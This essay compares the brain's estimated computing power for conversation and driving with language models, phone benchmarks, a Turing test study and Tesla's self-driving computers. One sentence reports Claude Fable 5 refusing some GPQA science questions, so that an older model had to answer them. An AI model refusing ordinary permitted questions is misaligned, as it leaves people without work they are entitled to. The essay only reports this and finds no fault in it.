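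Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex. The motor areas are smaller, under a tenth by most estimates. Adding some of the parietal lobe and the cerebellum brings the total to perhaps a third of the brain. This probably overstates what driving needs, because some of the visual cortex specialises in things like faces, and the motor areas also control muscles that driving doesn't use. But it leaves out the judgment and planning that a difficult junction requires.

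### Talking at the wheel

Talking and driving don't use entirely separate parts of the brain, since people do somewhat worse when they do both at once. *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task*, a review, describes an experiment by Just and colleagues in which road-keeping errors rose from 8.7 to 12.8 when drivers also had to listen to speech, and activity fell in brain areas that process spatial information. In another experiment it covers, by Uchiyama and colleagues, drivers followed a car while answering questions about grammar. Those with less activity in certain parietal and visual areas followed the car less well.

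Choi, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Increase in brain activation due to sub-tasks during driving*, gave people a real steering wheel and pedals, and also found more parietal activity when people only drove than when they did a second task as well. So a second task seems to take a shared resource away from the first, even though understanding speech and judging distances mostly happen in different parts of the brain. That resource may be attention, or a general system for controlling what the brain does next.

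Still, most people can talk while driving on an ordinary road and stay in their lane. This suggests that neither task uses nearly the whole brain, at least when neither is at its most difficult.

The brain's energy use gives little evidence about how much of its computing a task uses. When someone turns from resting to a demanding task, the energy use of the whole brain rises by only a few percent. This is consistent with the task using a small share of the brain's computing, but the share could be larger, because the areas that do the task are also active at rest, and some of that constant activity may be work the task depends on.

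### Ten bits per second

People's actions carry little information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the example of an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Top Tetris players manage about 7, and a champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18. Speech is at the high end, with 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

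The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has 6 million of these cells, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, about a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit around 10 bits per second, which is also the rate of a whole person's behaviour.

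Producing 10 bits per second of behaviour could still take a lot of computing power, because the rate measures how many alternatives a person chooses between, not how much work goes into the choice. In chess, for example, a position typically allows about 30 moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. At three minutes a move, the chess computer Deep Blue produced about 0.03 bits per second, and it did the equivalent of three trillion instructions a second to do so.

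The finding also covers only part of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, and not the fine control of the finger. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a reply by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. By their account, that control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei accepts the result for conscious tasks, calling it "airtight" in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

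For driving, this objection favours the chip. A human driver's brain has to coordinate the muscles of the arms, legs, neck and eyes. A driving computer sends out a steering angle and a level of braking or acceleration, and simple controllers do the rest. The computer still has to reduce a large amount of camera data to those few numbers, so its low output rate doesn't reduce the computing needed for vision. Zheng and Meister add that roads and junctions suit creatures that make decisions slowly, which also helps any machine that drives on them.

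They can't explain why the brain needs billions of neurons for such a slow stream of decisions. They suggest, among other things, that people constantly switch between very small tasks. A driver glances at the mirror, the edge of the road and a sign, and has to process each differently. Much of the brain's tissue may be there to set up and control these switches. If so, driving would use a larger share of the brain than the visual and motor areas alone, but this is speculation, as they say.

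### Chess players and insects

Some tasks need only a small part of a brain's computing power. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess with a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a human. That figure describes only Deep Blue's special chess chips, according to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998). Its general-purpose part ran at 1,000 MIPS, or one hundred-thousandth of his human estimate.

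Christiano makes the stronger claim that superhuman chess needs only a brain very much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes tested this with a quick comparison. He guessed that AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, has a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. If a parameter corresponds roughly to a synapse, the network is at least 20 times smaller than the bee's brain.

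But comparing operations instead of size gives a different answer. With Carlsmith's figures for spikes and FLOP per synapse, a bee's billion synapses perform between 10⁸ and 10¹¹ FLOP/s. A network like AlphaZero's uses most of its parameters once for each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position with 50 million parameters takes about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP. Evaluating one position a second would be within the bee's range. In its matches, though, AlphaZero evaluated tens of thousands a second, which takes over 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is at least a thousand times the top of the bee's range, and as much as the lower reference value for a human brain.

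Programs that need less computation support most of the claim. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, on a processor with several hundred million clock ticks a second, which is near the bottom of the bee's range. So an insect's computing power seems to be enough for chess at the level of the best humans, although "very much smaller" is harder to defend.

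Insects also show that steering by sight in real time doesn't take a big brain. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, yet it steers by sight through the air, follows smells, courts and fights. Zheng and Meister calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. But steering is only one part of driving, and a fly doesn't have to read road signs or guess what a cyclist is about to do. For recognising objects, Zheng and Meister make a similar comparison with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It has 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many as there are real ones in a few square millimetres of cortex. However, an artificial neuron may do less than a real one, and AlexNet made more mistakes than people do.

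### Is there a clean share at all?

Conversation and driving both depend more on outside knowledge than chess does. A conversation can turn to any subject. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may follow it, and that knowledge comes from life in general. Even keeping in lane seems to involve general-purpose parts of the brain. Oba, Hamada and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Correlates Predicting Lane-Keeping and Hazard Detection*, found that activity in the frontoparietal control network, which helps with many kinds of demanding task, predicted how accurately people kept their lane. On this view, it makes no sense to treat one piece of the brain as the driving part.

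The boundaries are indeed blurred, but a task that can draw on any part of the brain doesn't necessarily use every part at once. Byrnes notes that people often need a reminder before they recall something they know well, which suggests that most of a person's knowledge is inactive at any given moment.

The objection can only change the estimate so much. If talking used the entire brain instead of 3% of it, its share would rise about thirtyfold, but published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by far more than that. A larger share would also make it more likely that a machine that already does the task uses less computing power than the brain does, because the machine would be compared with a bigger part of the brain. The objection is more of a problem for predictions about tasks that machines can't yet do.

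With all this in mind, 3% to 30% is a reasonable range for talking and 10% to 50% for driving.

| Task | Share of the brain | FLOP/s if the brain does 10¹⁴ | FLOP/s if the brain does 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 3% to 30% | 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Driving | 10% to 50% | 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The low figure for talking is roughly the language network alone, and the high figure is three times Byrnes's minimum, to allow for hearing, speaking and thinking about what to say. The low figure for driving assumes the task needs only about half of the visual cortex and a little of everything else. The high figure adds general-purpose areas to the third of the brain that handles vision, space and movement. The upper limits are guesses, and less reliable than the 3%, which starts from a measurement.

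## How much computation does a conversation need?

A language model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it reads or writes. The model turns the token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In each layer, the chip multiplies each of the layer's parameters by a number from the list and adds the result to a running total. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same rule to work out what it costs companies to run their models.

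Speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so a model that writes 10 is comfortably faster. For a model with 8 billion parameters:

- operations per token: 2 × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10¹⁰
- at 10 tokens a second: 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

The model needs about 600 times less computing power than the lower reference value for the brain, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 6,000 times less than the higher one, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Even the share of the brain's computing power used for talking, 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is about 20 to 2,000 times what the model needs.

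### What the rule leaves out

The main omission is attention, in which each layer of a model compares every new token with all the earlier ones and blends in information from those that seem relevant. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, counts four operations for each earlier token, multiplied by the number of layers and the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A typical 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so each earlier token adds about 520,000 operations. After 1,000 tokens of conversation, attention adds only 3% to the computation needed for the next token. It doubles that computation after about 30,000 tokens, which is more than two hours of continuous speech.

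The calculation above covers only writing. A model also has to process the user's words and any instructions or documents, and each of those tokens takes as much computation as one it writes. If someone pastes in a 1,000-token page, the 8-billion-parameter model does 1.6 × 10¹³ operations before it can start its reply. Starting within half a second would take about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a third of the lower reference value. Ordinary conversation doesn't require this, because no person can read a page in half a second. Spoken words arrive slowly enough for the model to process each one as it comes, and it stores the intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation every time.

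The rule overestimates the computation for a few models. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family stores about 5 billion parameters, but more than 2 billion of them are in lookup tables, where the model reads only one row per token. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) therefore calls it "effective 2.3B", and 2.3 billion is the right number to use in the calculation.

### Larger models and hidden reasoning

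The best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have far more than 8 billion parameters. Most are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. At 10 tokens a second, it needs about 10¹² FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of the lower reference value but a third of the lowest estimate for talking's share.

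Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for the best assistants. But they can calculate how large a model would have to be to use up the margin. A model generating 10 tokens a second needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if it uses 5 trillion parameters for every token, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro uses.

Hidden reasoning closes the gap with the brain much faster. Many models now generate a long series of hidden tokens before they answer, and each one takes as much computation as a visible token. If a model generates 5,000 of them and the user expects an answer to begin within a second, it must run at 5,000 tokens per second or more.

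| Model and task | FLOP/s | Compared with 10¹⁴ | Compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 10 tokens a second | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5,000 times less | 50,000 times less |
| 8 billion parameters, 10 tokens a second | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 600 times less | 6,000 times less |
| 49 billion parameters in use, 10 tokens a second | 10¹² | 100 times less | 1,000 times less |
| 8 billion parameters, 5,000 hidden tokens in one second | 8 × 10¹³ | about the same | 12 times less |
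| 49 billion parameters in use, 5,000 hidden tokens in one second | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 times more | 2 times less |

The comparison in the last two rows is unfair because a person also stops to think about a hard question. In a minute of thought, a brain that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The larger model's 5,000 hidden tokens take 5 × 10¹⁴, a twelfth of that. The model would have to write about 60,000 hidden tokens to use as much computation as the person does in that minute, not counting the computation for attention, which is no longer small at that length. Models sometimes write this much on hard problems. So if the lower reference value is right, a large model that reasons at length can use as much computation as a brain or more, though small talk doesn't need such reasoning.

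### Listening and speaking

Speech takes extra computation, both to process what the user says and to produce a spoken reply. Most of the Gemma 4 models that accept sound process it in 40-millisecond pieces with a separate 305-million-parameter network. At 25 pieces a second, this network adds a small amount of computation, roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 doesn't use the separate network and processes the 40-millisecond pieces of audio directly, as if they were tokens. This model needs more computation to listen than to talk, because the pieces arrive several times faster than words. Listening takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while writing 10 tokens a second takes 2.4 × 10¹¹. The model transcribes speech well. In one test, it got about 3% of words wrong in Italian and 5% in German.

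For speaking, Apple's more powerful devices run a 20-billion-parameter model with only a billion parameters active. Listeners rated its conversational voice 4.24 out of 5, against 3.82 for Apple's existing system. Speech models commonly produce between 12 and 50 steps of sound a second, and at 50 steps a billion active parameters require 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Speaking, plus listening and writing with the 12-billion-parameter model, takes less than 10¹² FLOP/s in total, even if all three happen at once.

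Some systems use a single model that takes in and produces sound, so it can listen while it talks. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters and works in steps of 80 milliseconds. Its main network therefore needs about 1.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a smaller network fills in the details of each sound. Kyutai measured a delay of about 200 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics card. Researchers still use Moshi for comparison, and *When Intent Arrives Late* (2026) tested it alongside three other models, including VoiceChat-11B.

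People reply to each other after about 200 milliseconds. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) left 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns when they assembled artificial dialogues for *Human or Machine?*. To start a reply that quickly, a model has to process the speaker's last word or two and write the first few tokens of its answer, perhaps 10 tokens in all. For an 8-billion-parameter model, doing this in 0.2 seconds takes 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is five times the average rate for talking, but less than a hundredth of the lower reference value.

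Real systems are often slower, partly because they have to detect whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes a system that checks for this at regular intervals. It judged turns most accurately with intervals of 1.2 seconds, but it uses 0.6 seconds to reply sooner. A faster chip wouldn't remove this delay, because the system is waiting for more speech, but better training can help. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a delay of about 0.3 seconds for a newer single-model system that handled turns and pauses correctly 94% of the time.

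People also seem to accept much longer waits when a request takes work. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice assistants on tasks that required other software, such as looking something up. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 took about four seconds to say its first word, and a chain of separate programs for recognizing speech, composing a reply and speaking it took nearly nine.

### What phones and laptops can do

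Phones already run models of the sizes used in these calculations. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) gives results for 33 compressed models that ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each had to read 1,024 tokens and write 256. Their scores are averages across five tests, which cover software tool use, instruction following, factual recall, science and mathematics.

| Model | Parameters | Seconds to read and reply | Average score | Average score with a one-minute limit per answer |
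|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 billion, about 1 billion in use | 5.7 | 58 | 47 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 8.0 | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 21.4 | 63 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 9 billion | over 25 | 61 | 14 |

The 2.6-billion-parameter model did about 6.7 × 10¹² operations in eight seconds, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. A brain at the lower reference value would do 120 times as many in the same eight seconds. Nanbeige4.2-3B is much slower, but it writes 14 tokens a second, several times the speed of speech. Its score drops sharply under the one-minute limit because it can write only about 850 tokens in that time, so most of its hidden reasoning does not finish.

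Other phones and laptops are fast enough too. The smallest Gemma 4 model writes 52 tokens a second on a Samsung S26 Ultra and about 166 on an Apple laptop or desktop, according to *Gemma 4 E2B LiteRT LM*, a download page for the model. Writing 52 tokens a second takes 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, far below the phone's peak rating of around 10¹³. The gap is mainly because fetching parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

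A small model can be fast but unreliable. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a word game that ran small models on a phone at 30 to 35 tokens a second. The developers first asked the models for complete puzzles, each with a word, a category, a difficulty and five hints. The app needed an average of 2.5 attempts to get a usable puzzle, and making seven took over two minutes.

Small models come closest to the best ones in ordinary chat. On the website Arena, people compare replies from two models without knowing which is which, and the site turns their votes into ratings. In June 2026 the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had a rating of 1508. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture of experts that uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, had 1438. A gap of 70 points means people would prefer the top model about 60% of the time.

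At about 4 bits per parameter, Gemma 4 26B-A4B takes up 16 GB, so it fits on a well-equipped laptop. Generating 10 tokens a second takes 7.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, over a thousand times less than the lower reference value for the brain. Writing a thousand hidden tokens before each reply would take fewer operations than a brain at that value performs in a tenth of a second. Arena ratings are good evidence of a model's ability to hold a pleasant, sensible conversation, but weak evidence of expert knowledge, because voters partly reward style and many users ask easy questions.

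The gap is far wider in factual knowledge. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the phone benchmark, asks difficult questions from many professional fields. The best phone model, Ornith-1.0-9B, answered 15% correctly, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 79%. Most people would probably miss most of these questions too, so a phone model that scores 15% doesn't necessarily know less than an ordinary person. But a person is more likely to admit not knowing. When it didn't have the right answer, LFM2.5-2.6B declined to guess 79% of the time, compared with 33% for Nanbeige4.2-3B and 1% for one version of Qwen3.5 9B.

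Results for multi-step reasoning vary with the length and difficulty of the task. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, a version of Qwen3.5 9B got 79% on the phone benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports 93% for Claude Fable 5, with an older Claude model answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. But on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects, Claude Fable 5 got 53%, the laptop-sized Gemma 4 26B-A4B got 9%, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 got 5%. Long practical tasks are also hard for small models. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests work at a computer's command line, the smallest Gemma 4 model completed 3% of the tasks and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, completed 36%.

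By the standards set out earlier, a phone can therefore run a model that chats fluently. A good laptop can run one that comes close to well-informed chat, though its facts need checking. Matching the best assistants still takes larger models and, on hard questions, often a lot of hidden reasoning.

### Passing for a person

A stricter test of conversation is whether people can tell a machine from a human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the three-party version that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games that counted toward the results. A typical game had eight messages.

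Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some versions received only basic instructions, while others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
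| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so both models with the persona passed. GPT-4.5 passed easily, and interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. LLaMa's results were less consistent, at 45% with the students and 65% with the online group. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

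The models that passed were large. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. At 10 tokens a second, it needs 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 1/12 of the lower reference value and 1/120 of the higher one. Talking's share of the lower value is 3 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so on that estimate the model doesn't clearly need less computation than the brain uses for talking.

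The experiment doesn't show how large a model has to be to pass, because Jones and Bergen didn't look for the smallest one that could. Much of the difference in scores came from the instructions. The persona raised LLaMa's score from 38% to 56% without adding parameters. Interrogators also tested manner more than knowledge, making small talk in 61% of games and asking about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate reasons they gave for their choices included that a witness didn't know something any AI should know, so a model can lose by showing too much knowledge.

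Spoken conversation is harder to fake. Li and colleagues recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had evened out the pauses between turns, so slow replies didn't give the systems away.

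The systems came close to human level at logic and at remembering what someone had said. They did badly on rhythm, emphasis, emotion and human sounds such as breaths and "um". Fixing these failures might take more computation, or more suitable training might be enough. Apple's voice ratings suggest that a model with a billion active parameters can already produce fairly natural speech, although reading a message aloud well is easier than reacting to another person's tone.

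### GPT-3 and the brain's language areas

We can also compare a model with a brain by how much computation each uses for one small piece of thinking. Byrnes tried this in an exchange with Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware. Byrnes had argued that everything an adult has learned might fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card. As Byrnes understood him, Cannell objected that the brain uses an enormous number of synapses, and that using the same knowledge would take much more computation if it were compressed into far fewer numbers.

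If this were right, Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the brain should do much more thinking per operation than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which stores its knowledge compactly. He compared two quantities:

- 10% of the cortex, for the 0.3 seconds that one thought might take, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole: 3 × 10¹² FLOP
- one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3: 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP

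By this count, GPT-3 used a tenth as much computation as the brain. Byrnes called the analogy between a pass through GPT-3 and a human thought vague, but considered it good enough to show that the brain had no large advantage.

His figure for GPT-3 is too low. A forward pass, the ordinary processing of one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP with 175 billion parameters. A backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter during training, takes about twice as much. Together they take about 10¹² FLOP, so the brain uses three times as much computation as GPT-3, not ten. But a model that is only talking doesn't need the backward pass, and without it the factor is about nine, close to what Byrnes said. The 0.3 seconds is also about the time a person takes to say one token.

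Cannell answered that the brain might do only 10¹³ FLOP/s in total. In that case the language areas would use 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP in 0.3 seconds, about the same as GPT-3. He concluded that the two were roughly equal, given the uncertainty. Neither could settle the matter, because the answer depended on a tenfold difference in the estimate of the brain's total.

The choice of total matters less for a small model from 2026. The second-smallest Gemma 4 model, E4B, uses 4.5 billion parameters per token, so a forward pass takes 9 × 10⁹ FLOP.

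| Assumed total for the brain (FLOP/s) | 10% of it for 0.3 seconds (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Compared with Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹¹ | about the same | 30 times more |
| 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹² | 9 times more | 300 times more |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹³ | 90 times more | 3,000 times more |

Using the language network's 3% of the brain instead of Byrnes's 10% would cut all these factors to about a third. The small model would still need less computation than the language network in every row.

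Gemma 4 E4B is also better than GPT-3 at most things. GPT-3 got about 44% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects with four choices per question. Gemma 4 E4B gets 69% on a harder version with up to ten choices. It writes hidden reasoning before answering, and if it wrote 300 hidden tokens for every visible one, it would lose the advantage in the middle row. It can skip that step for casual conversation.

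Cannell's trade-off exists in today's models. A mixture of experts such as DeepSeek V4 Pro stores over 30 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so it uses more memory to reduce computation, much as he thinks the brain does. But Gemma 4 E4B stores about a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3 and does about a fortieth of the computation per token, which shows that models can become much smaller and need much less computation while getting better at conversation. Gemma has probably lost some of the obscure facts that a larger model can hold, so the comparison doesn't test whether the same knowledge can fit in less space.

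## How much computation does driving need?

Many times a second, a driving computer reads the cameras and other sensors, works out what is around the car, predicts how those things will move, chooses a path, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. A chatbot can safely take an extra second over a hard sentence, but a car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres in that time, so its designers have to set a deadline for completing these steps and build a computer that always meets it.

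### One cycle in a Tesla

Tesla published unusually full details of the computer it began putting in its cars in 2019, usually called Hardware 3 or HW3. It fits behind the glove compartment. WikiChip's *FSD Chip* lists the computer's inputs: eight outward-facing cameras, radar, twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors, GPS, maps, wheel rotation, steering angle, and a unit that senses acceleration and turning.

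The board holds two identical chips. Both receive all the sensor data, and each computes its own plan for what the car should do next. A small safety processor compares the plans, and the car acts only if they match. The computer then uses the sensors to check that the steering and brakes responded as commanded, and the cycle starts again.

*Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, an engineer's notes on the chip's launch, points out that Tesla didn't explain what the car does if the two plans keep disagreeing. The engineer suggested computing a third plan, for stopping safely, in every cycle, and thought this might take another chip. A reader replied that it wouldn't, because perhaps 99% of the work is interpreting the scene, and planning takes little computation after that. The 99% is a guess, but it fits the usual design, in which the networks that process images do most of the arithmetic.

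Tesla has since merged most of these stages into one large neural network that takes in images and produces driving commands. The computer still has to do the work of every stage, but nobody can now isolate the part of the network that does the predicting and count its operations.

### Operations per pixel

HW3's cameras each produce images of 1,280 by 960 pixels, 36 times a second. One of its chips has a peak rating of 73.7 TOPS, or 7.37 × 10¹³ operations per second. Then:

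- pixels in one image: 1,280 × 960 ≈ 1.23 million
- pixels from eight cameras: 9.8 million
- pixels per second: 9.8 million × 36 ≈ 354 million
- operations available per pixel: 7.37 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.54 × 10⁸ ≈ 208,000

A pair of human eyes has about 12 million colour-sensitive cells, and the eight cameras together have nearly as many pixels. The ball-catching program for the 286 did eighteen operations per pixel, so 208,000 per pixel is a generous allowance.

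It is also more than image recognition needs. EfficientNet-B2, the network that Carlsmith used in his estimate from the visual cortex, takes about 10⁹ operations for an image of 260 by 260 pixels, or 15,000 per pixel. Doing that much work on every pixel from a Tesla's cameras would take about 5 × 10¹² operations per second, 7% of one chip's rating. But driving is much harder than naming the main object in a photograph. The car has to estimate the distance and speed of everything around it, combine eight views into one scene, and keep track of a cyclist who has disappeared behind a lorry.

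Another way to save computation is to process fewer pixels. The American company comma.ai sells a small windscreen-mounted device that runs openpilot, an open-source program that steers, brakes and accelerates several hundred models of ordinary car while the driver watches the road. Its recent devices use the Snapdragon 845, a Qualcomm chip that appeared in phones in 2018. The program shrinks the views from two road-facing cameras to 512 by 256 pixels each and processes them 20 times a second, for a total of 5.2 million pixels per second, about a seventieth of what HW3 receives. The chip is rated at about 3 TOPS, so openpilot has more operations available per pixel than HW3 does. However, the smaller images contain less detail, and openpilot is mainly good at staying in lane and keeping its distance, not at driving whole journeys through a city.

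### What the ratings count

The computers in use span nearly three orders of magnitude.

| Computer | Rated TOPS | Power | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Standard of driving reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot's phone chip | about 3 | a few watts | about 30 | Supervised, mostly lane and distance keeping |
| Tesla HW3 | 74 per chip, 147 for two | 72 W for the computer | 68 rated, perhaps 28 in practice | Supervised |
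| Tesla AI4 | about 256 | perhaps 45 W per chip | 224 or 384 | Driverless in limited areas |
| Tesla AI5 | 2,000 to 2,500 | unclear | unclear | Not yet in cars |
| Nvidia Orin | 254 | up to about 60 W | 205 | Supervised with one or two chips, driverless in limited areas with four |
| Nvidia Thor | about 1,000 | up to about 130 W | 273 | Supervised, and chosen for some newer driverless taxis |
| Waymo's computer | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | Driverless in limited areas |

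The Nvidia power figures are for closely related versions that the company sells for robots. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American driverless taxi service, doesn't publish the rating of the computer in its cars.

Makers can inflate a computer's speed rating by counting a redundant processor. At the 2019 launch, Tesla rated HW3 at 144 TOPS, and VentureBeat compared that with 21 TOPS for Nvidia's Xavier, which makes Tesla's computer look seven times as fast. But Tesla's figure counts both of HW3's processors, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla's New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019) explains that the second is there for redundancy and cross-checking, not for extra performance. Nvidia's reply, *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, put Xavier at 30 TOPS. By these ratings, one Tesla chip, at 74 TOPS, is about two and a half times as fast as one Xavier.

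In Tesla's 2019 design, each of the two HW3 chips made a complete driving plan by itself, so only one chip's computing power should be counted. Some people who have examined Tesla's later software report that it splits work across both chips. If so, the combined 147 TOPS should be counted, and the car has lost some of its protection against a chip failure.

Real programs also fall short of the peak. In slides for the 2019 Hot Chips conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who designed HW3 at Tesla, listed targets of more than 50 TOPS per chip and about 80% utilisation. At 80%, a chip would do about 59 TOPS of useful work. That utilisation is high for a neural network chip, and it is harder to reach in a car than in a data centre. A data centre can process many requests together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory many times, while a car has to process each image as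 soon as it arrives.

AI4, the successor to HW3, has the least reliable rating in the table. The 256 TOPS figure comes from ampheo's *Tesla FSD Chip Microarchitecture*, which gives HW3's power for one chip but its speed for two, so the AI4 figure could also be for one chip or two. AI4's memory bandwidth is uncertain too. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* gives 384 GB/s, while Chinese reports give 224 GB/s.

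AI5 hasn't reached customers' cars. The Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu, in *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), gives it 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS and 72 GB of memory, and says mass production may start in 2027. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said AI5 will be up to 40 times better than AI4 "by some metrics", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. The TOPS figures make AI5 only eight to ten times as fast as AI4, so if those figures are right, rated speed can't be one of those metrics. Tom's Hardware also estimated a memory bandwidth of at least 768 GB/s, but it assumed AI5 uses the fast memory found in graphics cards. The Hungarian report says it uses LPDDR5, a type common in phones.

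### The computer that was supposed to be enough

Tesla's HW3 computer is the closest thing to a large experiment on how little computing power a car needs to drive itself. Tesla put it in about 4 million cars, promised it would be enough for full self-driving, and spent seven years writing software for it.

Tesla told buyers in 2016 that every car it was making had "full self-driving hardware", according to Electrek (2026). It then replaced the computer with a new one, HW3. In March 2019 Musk wrote, in a post that Teslarati reproduces, that anyone who had bought the self-driving package would get HW3 free and that the cars needed no new sensors or wiring. From then on Tesla described its cars as having all the hardware they needed and charged up to $15,000 for the software, which it calls Full Self-Driving (FSD).

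Musk began to retreat in January 2025, when he said Tesla would probably have to replace the computers of people who had bought FSD. But that October, Tesla's finance chief told investors that it had "not completely given up on HW3" (Quartz, 2026).

In April 2026, Musk told investors on a call that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He blamed its memory bandwidth, which is one-eighth of AI4's. He called memory bandwidth "the choke point" for networks that generate their output one piece at a time, as language models do. Tesla offered affected owners either a discount on a newer car or a replacement computer and cameras, to be installed in small factories it had not yet built.

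Meanwhile Tesla made a smaller version of its newest software for the old computer using distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case the network that runs on AI4. The first drivers received this version, FSD v14 Lite, on 29 June. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* (2026) lists what it added, including parking, reversing and better handling of merges and pedestrians. The software still required a driver to supervise it.

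A wider release followed on 21 July, and within two weeks some owners reported that their computers were overheating. The software hands control back to the driver when the board passes 90°C. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026) says that several owners measured 96°C and a few said the computer had failed outright. In *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers To Overheat*, Stumpf found claims of up to 102°C, but also many owners whose cars were fine. The same fault code had appeared for years before v14 Lite, usually because of low coolant or a blocked radiator, and Tesla hasn't confirmed that the software caused the problem.

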